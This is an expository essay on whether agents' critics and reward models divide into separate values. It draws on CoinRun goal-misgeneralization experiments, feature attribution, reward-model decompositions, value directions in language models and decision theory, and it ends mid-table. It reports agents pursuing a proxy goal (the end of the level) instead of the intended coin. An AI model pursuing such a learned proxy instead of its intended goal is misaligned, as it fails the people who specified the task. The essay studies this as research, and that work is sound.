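| Picture | $c + w$ | $3c - w$ | $s$, where $s = c + w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| Coin only | +1% | +3% | +1% |
| Wall only | +1% | −1% | +1% |

The first two columns are different functions that agree in training but differ on a picture with only a wall. The first and last columns are the same function in different coordinates, so they agree on every picture.

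### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper on goal misgeneralization, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

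An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the number it collects means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun*, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that only moved right, with or without jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

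Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. Agents trained on more of these levels ran past the coin less often in the test. A reader of their results estimated that moving the coin in 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third. Even a few levels with the coin away from the wall can lead training to favour one of the functions that fit the ordinary levels equally well.

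### What happened to the coin feature?

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same project, put the 2020 team's published network into levels with moved coins. It ignored the coins too. When they applied the team's attribution tools to these levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. The single coin feature was gone as well. Instead, several features included coins, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

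Jacob Hilton, a member of the 2020 team, agreed in a comment on the post that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he gave several reasons for caution about the attributions, so it may be wrong to conclude that the critic never responded to coins.

One was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the changed levels both to choose the feature directions and to compute the attributions. NMF keeps only the most important patterns, so it might leave out a coin direction whose attribution had weakened but not fallen to zero. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then computing their attributions on the changed ones. This is a practical form of the basis problem, because the data used to find the features partly determine which features get reported.

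Hilton also pointed out that a weaker attribution can have two causes. An attribution is an activation times an average slope, so either the early layers respond less to a moved coin or the later layers make less use of that response. Hilton expected a mixture. The changed levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, without the grey squares that show the agent's speed. The coin feature had responded to one of those squares, so removing them could also have affected it.

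### Testing the critic directly

In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's value estimates without analyzing features. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin had no significant effect at any stage.

Our invented critic, $5 + 3z_1 + 2z_2$, therefore puts too much weight on the coin. The function $5 + 5z_2$, which also fits the training levels but ignores the coin, better describes what these agents learned. However, an average can hide effects that differ from picture to picture, and the result applies to the agents that Koch and colleagues trained and may not hold for the 2020 network.

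They also computed attribution maps, this time from the slope of $V$ with respect to each pixel. They used only the sizes of the slopes because the signs were too hard to interpret. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. From the maps alone, they could say only that the wall seemed more important and the coin might still matter somewhat.

A final test showed that the critic had learned to predict reward near the end wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Koch and colleagues changed the wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so a policy that followed the critic should have stopped there or turned back. But in all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

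The agent can pursue something other than what its critic values because it doesn't use the critic to choose actions. The critic only helps to train the policy, and in the training levels moving right and approaching the wall were the same thing. Even a perfect list of the terms in the critic's value function would have been a wrong description of what this agent pursued.

### Attributions and experiments

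Could a coin have a positive attribution and still make no difference when we remove it? It could, even within a single network. Take a critic for which either object is enough to raise the estimate from 5 to 10:

$$V = 5 + 5(z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2).$$

For a picture with both objects, integrated gradients attributes 2.5 to the coin and 2.5 to the wall, but removing the coin leaves $V$ at 10. In this example, a coin in the middle of a level would raise $V$ by 5, so it was important to test the coin away from the wall as well as next to it. Koch and colleagues found no such effect in their critic.

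*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can't reliably beat random guessing about how a model's output responds when a feature changes near its present value. Linear here means that in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. The result holds if the model can be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as reasonably large neural networks.

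A single curved term shows why. Suppose a coin's term in $V$ rises from 0 to 4 as the coin comes into view, then falls to 3 when it is fully visible. Its attribution for a fully visible coin is $3 - 0 = 3$, although making the coin slightly more visible was lowering the estimate. Completeness makes the attribution measure the total change from the starting point, but the effect of a small change depends only on how the term behaves near the current input. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the methods work for linear models. For other models, they recommend changing the input many times and recording the output.

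Researchers who study game-playing agents haven't always tested their interpretations with experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from papers that used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a model's output. Only three of the claims had experimental support beyond the maps. In the game Breakout, for example, a map highlighted a gap in a wall of bricks, which seemed to confirm the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting didn't follow the gap as that idea predicts.

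Experiments have weaknesses too. Atrey and colleagues warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. The experimenter also has to think of the right thing to change. An experimenter would be unlikely to test a curved yellow-brown background shape, but the attributions highlighted it. They also located the buzzsaw feature, which made the edit possible. An experiment on whole pictures can show that $V$ doesn't respond to the coin, but not whether the network has a coin detector that doesn't affect $V$.

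### Later experiments

Some later work tries to prevent the problem during training. In Armstrong and colleagues' method, an agent explores levels where the coin has been moved, without receiving any reward, and then forms two hypotheses about what the reward was for. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. After a person picked the second, the agent trained on it and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without a person's help, did so in 65.42%.

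*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods on similar tasks, including one in which a mouse learns to find cheese in the corner of a maze. To check that poor results came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from incompetence, the researchers also scored the agents with a reward, never used in training, for reaching the corner.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested behaviour much more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. They fitted a score for each object to an agent's choices, so that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent would prefer one object to the other. The scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in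 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fit.

Averaging the scores by shape and by colour showed that shape usually mattered more. In an earlier maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, however, an agent trained to find a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem. The scores describe the policy, not the critic, and the researchers chose to divide the objects by shape and colour. But anyone can check the predictions without examining the network's internals.

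Naderi and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of critics, changing one part of a Crafter scene at a time. In 95.61% of cases, the critic's value estimate was higher with both an iron pickaxe and a diamond than with only one or neither. This alone doesn't show that the two interact, because a critic that added a separate positive term for each would pass the same test.

Another of their results makes that explanation less likely. When they gave the agent the inventory from a late stage of the game, the estimate fell in both early and late scenes for 89.1% of the pairs tested. Each achievement gives a reward only once, so an agent with a full inventory has probably already collected most of the available reward. If an iron pickaxe also lowers the estimate when no diamond is in view, but raises it when one is, the critic can't be additive in pickaxe and diamond. A negative term for the pickaxe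 would then reflect the rewards already collected rather than an aversion to pickaxes.

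## Do reward models and game-playing networks split into separate values?

The CoinRun agents didn't use their critics to choose moves. A reward model has more influence, because developers train language models to give the answers it scores highest. If the score is a sum of parts for helpfulness, honesty and length, a developer would want to know how much each part counts.

Most reward models are language models whose last layer feeds a linear value head. They learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred one answer to the other. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two answers into a probability:

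$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The score is linear in the last layer's activations, so it is additive in every linear basis, and researchers have to choose the coordinates. They have tried human concepts, labelled ratings, principal components and sparse features.

### One reward with three sets of weights

Suppose a score depends on an answer's helpfulness $h$ and its length $l$, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

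$$r = 3h - l.$$

Helpful answers tend to be longer, so let the correlation between $h$ and $l$ be 0.8. Principal component analysis (PCA) then gives the coordinates $p = (h+l)/\sqrt2$ and $q = (h-l)/\sqrt2$, with variances 1.8 and 0.2. A third analyst might want a measure of helpfulness that is uncorrelated with length, and use $h' = h - 0.8l$ together with $l$. The last column gives the two terms for a long answer of average helpfulness ($h = 0$, $l = 1$):

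| Coordinates | Weights | Terms for the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ and $l$ | 3 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
| $p$ and $q$ | 1.41 and 2.83 | 1 and −2 |
| $h'$ and $l$ | 3 and 1.4 | −2.4 and 1.4 |

The weight on length is −1 when $h$ is held fixed and +1.4 when $h'$ is held fixed, because among answers with the same $h'$, the longer one is also more helpful.

In the principal components, both weights are positive, and $p$ accounts for 69% of the variance in the scores. Someone who labelled $p$ "long, thorough answers" could conclude that the model rewards length. The components also depend on the units. If we measure length in units half as large, the first component's share falls from 69% to 49%, although every answer keeps its score.

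### Chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 for the position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, approximated this value by

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_5 d_5 + b),$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_5$ are the player's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. They fitted the weights to 100,000 positions at many points during training. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights had settled close to the piece values that chess players commonly use.

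A second fit used six concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Material began to matter after 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter from about 32,000. Space came late and had a small weight, while the imbalance between the two sides' pieces contributed almost nothing.

The inputs to these formulas are facts about the board, so rotating the network's activations can't change the weights. The weights do depend on which concepts McGrath and colleagues chose. A queen usually adds mobility and threats, so its weight in the first fit includes their value. Adding mobility to that fit's concepts would probably lower the queen's weight. In the second fit, the queen has no weight of its own.

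McGrath and colleagues minimised the average absolute error, because minimising the squared error gave systematically lower piece weights. If AlphaZero's value had exactly this form, both methods would have found the same weights, so the formula is only an approximation.

A human concept can also differ from the network's nearest equivalent. When researchers predicted Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations, 12 of the most extreme errors overrated White's position, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them in advance.

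The same tests on a second training run showed concepts developing in much the same way. But similar concepts didn't always lead to similar choices. In one standard opening, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while two others strongly favored a different reply.

These fits show correlations, and they are hard to test by changing one concept at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so at least two concepts change together.

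### Labelled ratings

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose coordinates are named from the start. A linear layer on a frozen Llama-3 8B model learns from eight labelled data sets to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called the gate uses the prompt to give each rating a weight $g_i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

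Most of the ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each:

$$R = \sum_i g_i(\text{prompt})\,\left(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\right).$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the correlation with verbosity zero on one reference data set. This adjustment is the step from $h$ to $h'$ in the example, except that it also changes the score. On another data set, the correlation might be different, which would make the adjustment too large or too small.

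ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The ordinary reward model that supplied its frozen layers scored 83.6.

ArmoRM computes its score from 19 separate terms, so the division is part of the model and not just one way of describing it. But the labels determine what the terms mean. If the people who rated helpfulness were swayed by length, the helpfulness coordinate will respond to length too. The weights also change with the request, because the gate can make safety count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a maths problem.

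*reward-lens* (2026) compared ArmoRM layer by layer with Skywork, a reward model that outputs a single score. In Skywork, the gap between two answers' scores typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, regardless of which quality the answers differed in. In ArmoRM, the gap reached half its final size earlier, and the depth at which it did so varied much more from pair to pair.

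### Principal components

Labels are expensive, so Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for coordinates in ordinary comparisons. For each of 550,000 pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. They then applied PCA to the differences and used each component as a reward head of its own. The table shows which of the first 100 components best predicted preferences of each kind, with its accuracy:

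| Quality | Gemma-2B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 9 and 26 (0.798) | 10 (0.899) |
| Storytelling | 12 (0.825) | 5 (0.912) |
| Linguistic creativity | 12 (0.885) | 37 (0.981) |
| Scientific rigour | 34 (0.881) | 0 (0.964) |
| Humour | 9 (0.964) | 7 and 37 (0.952) |

The two models group the qualities differently, and renumbering the components would not remove the difference. Humour shares a component with user-friendliness in one model and with creativity in the other. Picking the best of 100 components on a small test set also inflates the scores. If all 100 performed at chance, the best would be expected to score about 0.64 on 80 examples. The best actual scores are far above that, so some components do carry information about these qualities.

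However, PCA finds the main ways in which the paired answers differ, and doesn't show which differences people like. If we swap the preferred and rejected answers in every pair, each difference $z$ becomes $-z$, but the covariance matrix, which determines the components, doesn't change. A population with exactly the opposite tastes would therefore produce the same components. This is also why the components' signs are arbitrary.

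At a later step, a few examples of a new user's preferences determine how to weight the components. With five examples of each quality, the weighted components reached an average accuracy of 0.900 on Gemma-2B, compared with 0.714 for a single trained head. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 0.848, so most of the improvement didn't depend on PCA. The components had a clearer advantage on Llama-3 8B, where they reached 0.931, compared with 0.875 for the better kind of random direction and 0.844 for the single head. Luo and colleagues didn't examine all the components by hand, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

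### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also be part of the reward model itself. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues used ordinary text to train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model. For the 8B model, the SAE has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the later layers, attached a linear head to the features, and trained the head and the earlier layers on human comparisons, keeping the SAE's encoder fixed.

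GPT-4o labeled the features based on texts that activated them. The feature labeled "calculations and programming" had a weight of $+0.00080$, "ethical considerations" $+0.00071$, and "harmful actions and advice" $-0.00088$. Some labels fit their features only loosely. For example, one text that activated the "ethical considerations" feature merely invited the user to ask more questions.

The head takes only the features as input, so there is no reconstruction error. The encoder's rule for switching features off makes them a preferred basis, so the list of terms is well defined within this network. But SAEs trained with different random seeds often find different features, so another seed could have produced a reward model with a different list. The earlier layers also changed after the SAE was trained, so a feature may not have kept its original meaning.

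On RewardBench 2, an updated version of the test, the model scored 73.6. A version with random weights in place of the trained encoder scored 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5, so good performance is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change one value on its own. They selected the feature most associated with safe answers on one data set and multiplied its weight in the head. On a different data set, the scores of the preferred answers to safety-related prompts rose, while other scores hardly moved. The head is a sum, so changing a weight always changes the scores of texts that activate the feature, and no others. The experiment does show that the feature picks out safe answers in new data, but not how a language model trained on the altered scores would behave.

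*SAFER* (2025) uses safety-related features of an existing reward model to decide how to corrupt or clean its training data.

### Which results survive another run?

Reward models for many users have the same problem with coordinates in a very clear form. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write user $u$'s reward as

$$r_u = e \cdot V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

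Here $e$ contains the activations for an answer, the columns of $V$ are a few reward directions, $\bar w$ contains the weights common to everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from those weights. As with any linear head, adjusting the weights can cancel out an invertible change to the columns of $V$, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only products such as the shared direction $V\bar w$.

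This direction was almost identical across ten random seeds, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Across five train-test splits, the similarity was 0.865. The individual deviations didn't improve predictions on either of two real data sets, although the method could recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted.

The shared direction was nearly perpendicular to the value head of the reward model that supplied the activations (cosines of 0.01 and 0.05), yet their scores had correlations of 0.63 and 0.75. Similarly, in the helpfulness example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the scores they give, $h$ and $l$, have a correlation of 0.8. So the angle between two heads is a poor guide to whether they reward different things.

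To interpret the shared direction, they compared it with directions for eleven named concepts. A language model wrote pairs of answers that differed in one concept, and the average difference in activations gave that concept's direction. The eleven directions overlapped so much that they amounted to only about 3.5 independent ones.

A fixed list of names doesn't fully determine the coordinates either, because the directions depend partly on which language model writes the examples. When a second model wrote answers for six concepts from the same instructions, the average similarity between the directions from the two models' texts was only 0.667. For "repetition", it was −0.248, so the two directions were partly opposite. The disagreement didn't come from too few examples, since directions from two halves of one model's texts had similarities of at least 0.85.

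### Searching for value without labels

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to find a value direction in agents that play Pong, without telling the search which situations were good. In a two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If $s$ is a situation seen by one player and $s'$ is the same situation seen by the opponent, a value $f$ should satisfy $f(s) = -f(s')$. They trained a linear probe on the activations for such pairs to minimise

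$$\left(f(s) + f(s')\right)^2 + \alpha\left[(1 - |f(s)|)^2 + (1 - |f(s')|)^2\right].$$

The second part prevents the useless solution $f = 0$ by rewarding values close to 1 or −1.

The method worked in the late layers of the critic. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These features also reverse when the players swap places. A probe that gives 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own has a loss of zero. During an even rally, the true value might be 0.2 for one player and −0.2 for the other. With $\alpha = 1$, that gives a loss of $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$, so training favors the ball's position over the true value.

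Probes trained on the critic's estimates did find value information in the policy network, but this doesn't show that the policy used it. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration and didn't measure the probes' accuracy. They suggest correcting for the ball's position, but doubt that anyone could list all such features in a more complex game.

### Value directions in language models

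Recent work on language models mostly looks for a single direction of value. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and computed a score for each task from the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the models' activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

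In Gemma, they also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. The model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the added direction. A random direction of equal strength had no effect.

How the direction ranks tasks depends on the model's persona. With the usual persona, the model's activations scored higher on this direction for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When the prompt asked for an evil persona, the order reversed. The direction seems to track how much the current persona favours a task overall, without dividing that preference into separate values.

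Training on preferences can change what such a direction responds to. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 models to prefer particular words. After training, the preferred word had the highest value in 36% of trials, up from 21%. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that activating a direction for good or bad internal states influenced later choices in seven models. The effect emerged during preference training and was nearly absent in a model without it.

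*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether models separate moral, grammatical and economic good. The researchers wrote sentences for which people's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.46. It rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10.

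When Cho and colleagues reversed the part of the activations along the moral direction, the model's grammar ratings became more accurate. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. So changing the moral value also changed the grammatical and economic ones. The ratings would still be correlated if we chose coordinates in which the three directions are perpendicular, because the model rates whole sentences. In the larger closed models, moral and grammatical ratings weren't entangled in this way, though moral and economic ratings often were.

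In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value in individual coordinates of the residual stream. They could predict whether a model would solve a problem about as accurately from fewer than 1% of the coordinates as from all of them. Setting the top 1% to zero, one layer at a time, reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Setting random coordinates to zero had almost no effect.

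This may be weaker evidence for a few "value neurons" than it looks because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, their selection may overlap with the stream's outlier channels. If so, the damage might have little to do with value. Accuracy on two tests of factual knowledge barely changed, which is some evidence against general damage, but recalling a fact takes fewer steps than solving a maths problem.

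Even for a single concept, the best direction can depend on how we use it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for changing them. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best detector was not the best direction for steering. Good detectors account for how activations vary together, while steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between two average activations. A direction that accurately measures how much a model favours something may therefore not be the best one for changing its preferences.

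## Is there a fact about what an agent values for its own sake?

Someone who wants a hammer to hang up a picture wants it because they have a further goal and believe a hammer will help. Someone with a headache usually just wants it to stop. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, calls the first desire derived and the second basic. Much of the interest in the terms of a value function comes from the hope that they are an agent's basic desires, the things it values for their own sake. But the terms change with the coordinates, so perhaps there is no fact about which desires are basic.

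### Means and ends in the same sum

Settling the coordinates wouldn't be enough. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor, where it may pass a gem at the next step and always reaches a chest two steps later. The gem pays 8. The chest pays 10, but only if the agent carries a key. With a discount of 0.9, the chest is now worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. Let $g$ be 1 if there is a gem and $k$ be 1 if the agent has the key. Then an accurate critic computes

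$$V = 8g + 8.1k.$$

This function is additive, and the meanings of $g$ and $k$ are undisputed. Yet the key has the larger term, even though it gives no reward itself, because the critic assigns value to a means based on the reward it leads to.

We can partly undo this by comparing successive estimates. When nothing is random, the reward at each step is the current estimate minus 0.9 times the next one. For an agent with the key and no gem, the estimates are 8.1, 9 and 10, then 0 once the chest is open. The first two steps give $8.1 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0$ and $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, and the last gives 10, so the critic's estimates imply that the reward comes when the chest opens.

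However, a reward is only a number that arrives at a certain time. In the coin game, 10 arrives when the agent touches a coin, beside a wall, at the right-hand end of the level. To say which of these the reward is for, we have to describe the moment, and that again means choosing coordinates. (A designer may also pay an agent for means, for instance by adding a small reward for each key to speed up learning.)

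People who list pros and cons can run into a related problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing between a small, expensive, central flat and a larger, cheaper one in the suburbs. With scores for location, size and cost, the central flat gets −2 and the suburban one 0. If we add scores for the short commute and for getting up later, the central flat wins by 0 to −2. But the commute and the extra sleep are much of what made the location good, so the longer list counts them twice.

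### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Decision theory has a well-developed account of how the value of one thing depends on the value of others. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigned desirability to propositions, such as "I win the lottery", instead of to objects or features. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, glosses it as "news value". If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

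$$D(A \text{ or } B) = D(A)\,P(A \mid A \text{ or } B) + D(B)\,P(B \mid A \text{ or } B).$$

Here $P(A \mid A \text{ or } B)$ is the probability of $A$, given that $A$ or $B$ is true. The rule takes an average rather than a sum because making good news less specific doesn't make it better. If two parks are equally good for a picnic, learning that it will be in one or the other is just as welcome as learning that it will be in the first.

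Suppose winning the lottery and travelling the world has a desirability of 10, winning and staying at home has 0, and you are 90% sure you would travel if you won. Then winning has a desirability of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. This makes winning look like a mere means to travelling, but we can split "win and travel" in the same way, into travelling with a friend, at 12, and travelling alone, at 8. If these are equally likely, the average is again 10. We could split each of them further by the weather. The same averaging rule connects every level with the next, so we can't use it to identify 9, 10 or 12 as the desirability of a final end.

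The textbook describes a level at which further splitting stops making a difference. Take someone who ultimately cares about only two things, being free from pain and being admired:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 5 | 0 |
| Pain | 1 | −5 |

Each of the four combinations specifies everything this person cares about, so its desirability doesn't depend on their beliefs, but the desirability of pain, with admiration left unspecified, does. If the person is 90% sure of being admired when in pain, the desirability of pain is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$. If they are only 10% sure, it is −4.4.

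This is progress, because the four numbers separate what the person wants from what the person believes. But each number belongs to a whole package, and a list of ends has to divide the packages into parts. We can also describe the packages by whether the person is pain-free and whether there is a "match", meaning the person is both pain-free and admired or neither. The four-corner test for additivity gives −1 in the original description and 11 in the new one. If we merged all packages that are equally desirable, the only coordinate left would be desirability itself.

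The textbook suggests a test that excludes some descriptions. If happiness is a basic desire, then more happiness should always be an improvement when everything else the agent cares about stays the same. Being admired passes this test, since it raises desirability with or without pain. A match fails, because it is good for someone without pain (5 instead of 0) and bad for someone in pain (−5 instead of 1). But a linear value head passes the test in every linear basis, so the test can't be used to choose among those bases.

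Separating the two kinds of value by definition doesn't help either. *The intrinsic value of risky prospects* shows that, in one development of Jeffrey's theory, the value of any prospect is the sum of an instrumental part, which comes only from the possible outcomes, and an intrinsic part. But we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can apply this.

### Only estimates and rankings?

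The simplest answer is that there is no fact about what an agent values for its own sake, only the critic's estimates and the ranking they imply, which are the same in all coordinates. A list of ends would then be one of many possible summaries of them. Many economists similarly treat preferences as a compact record of choices, and *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) defends a behavioural reading of preference and utility.

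Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, object that a bare ranking of options explains and predicts little. "I preferred it" is a poor explanation of why someone became a teacher rather than a banker, and a ranking of familiar options doesn't cover new ones. They therefore explain choices by the properties that matter to a person in each context and a ranking of bundles of those properties.

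One of their characters, Polite Pauline, likes big fruit but avoids taking the last of a kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. If there are two big bananas, she takes a banana. No single ranking of the fruits yields both choices, but a ranking of bundles of properties does, with "big and polite" above "small and polite", and "small and polite" above "big" alone. We can use this ranking to predict that she will take one of two small plums over a single big mango, even if nobody has seen her choose either fruit.

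To infer such properties from choices, a researcher must first fix a set of candidates. If the set includes properties as specific as "being this apple in this basket", the method can explain any choices, so its explanations are uninformative. Even with a sensible set, several explanations may fit. Dietrich and List would then favour properties that make an observable difference to choices, and short lists of properties that change little between contexts. They would also use other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons.

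Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, asks what makes a property matter. If you prefer coffee to tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the colour of the cup predicts your choice just as well as the taste does. As with the coin and the wall, an experiment could distinguish the two explanations, here by serving coffee in a blue cup, but designing it requires someone to think of taste and colour as separate properties.

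Someone who believes only in estimates and rankings has a good reply to the complaint about prediction. We need properties to extrapolate from a person's few observed choices, but we can run a trained critic on any picture, so a list of ends would only summarize the critic's estimates more briefly.

That seems right for a critic that no longer learns. If the critic is still learning, we can't tell from the estimates of 8 and 8.1 that the key's term will disappear if keys stop opening chests, while the gem's term will stay. If we count such changes among the facts about the agent, we have accepted something very like the difference between means and ends.

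### Reading the list off the mechanism

Another answer is that the agent's own machinery settles the matter. In a layer of ReLU neurons that are sometimes off, the division into terms belongs to the network and not to the person describing it. (This has to mean the network's actual units, since free alignment maps can make almost any list fit.)

The trouble is that networks with different units can agree about everything. Let $t$ be an agent's position relative to a flag, from −3 to 3 screen widths, and compare two critics:

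$$V_A = \text{ReLU}(t+1) - \text{ReLU}(t-1),$$

$$V_B = 2 + \text{ReLU}(-t-1) - \text{ReLU}(1-t).$$

| Position | Estimate of both | Terms in A | Terms in B, besides the constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = -2$ | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −3 |
| $t = 2$ | 2 | 3 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

All four neurons are on at some positions and off at others, so the architecture fixes both lists. Going by the lists, A is attracted to places beyond the flag and B is averse to places before it. But their estimates are equal at every position, so choices based on them would always be the same. It is hard to believe that one agent seeks a good and the other avoids an evil.

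The mechanism does affect what an agent will come to value, because A and B would learn differently. Suppose the reward at $t = 2$ is higher than expected, and one step of gradient descent adjusts the weights and the constant of each value head. In A, the estimate at $t = 2$ rises by $3^2 + 1^2 + 1 = 11$ units and the estimate at $t = -2$ by 1 unit. In B, both rise by 1 unit, because neither neuron was on at $t = 2$. But this difference doesn't show which terms are ends, since a key could have its own neuron too.

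The philosopher Aronowitz argues that part of what people value lies in how they divide up the possibilities. In Aronowitz's example, Masha grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks mixing meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds the values she has disavowed.

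Aronowitz accepts that such divisions can merely reflect values located elsewhere, as in a program that walks through hedge mazes, if its designer first fixed the reward and then chose the most useful representation for it. We could guess the program's task from what it represents, since a hedge trimmer needs the height of the hedges and a walker needs only the floor plan, but the reward already explains the representation. But human divisions also come from other sources, such as language. In one experiment, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a person in a film changed direction.

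A bad division can also be a simple mistake. Hamza wants to protect birds and knows that visibly coated windows are safer for them, but he sorts the windows in the shop by whether they have one pane or two. Most people would say that he values birds and planned badly. On Aronowitz's view, he is ambivalent if he does this consistently, and he could become coherent either by sorting differently or by caring less about birds. This view gives a habit a lot of weight, and Aronowitz isn't sure that the verdict on a similar case is intuitive.

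If Aronowitz is right, the coordinates an agent uses are evidence about its values, but the coordinates an analyst prefers are not. An encoder trained only for one reward resembles the maze program. A reward model built on a frozen language model is closer to Masha, because the language model learned its distinctions by predicting text and was not adjusted to fit the preferences the reward model is supposed to represent.

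### Taking the coordinates from the world

We could also ignore the agent's internals and describe it by how it responds to changes in its environment. An agent would then value coins if adding a coin reliably raised its estimate of future reward, whatever else was in view. By this standard, the CoinRun critic that didn't respond to moved coins doesn't value them. The coordinates are now features of the environment that anyone can observe, and the coin and the wall are separate because we can move one without the other.

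In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the philosopher David Lewis gives a general reason to think that responses can't settle everything. He describes an interpretation of a person as two functions, one that gives each possible world a probability and one that gives it a desirability. If two worlds are alike in all the person's evidence and behaviour, we can swap their probabilities and desirabilities, and the new interpretation will fit the person's behaviour as well as the old one did.

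An example from Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, makes this vivid. Mary orders a mushroom soup. In one world she gets ordinary soup, and in another she gets soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. With some numbers added, two interpretations of Mary are:

| | Ordinary soup | Kangaroo soup |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | probability 0.99, desirability 10 | probability 0.01, desirability 0 |
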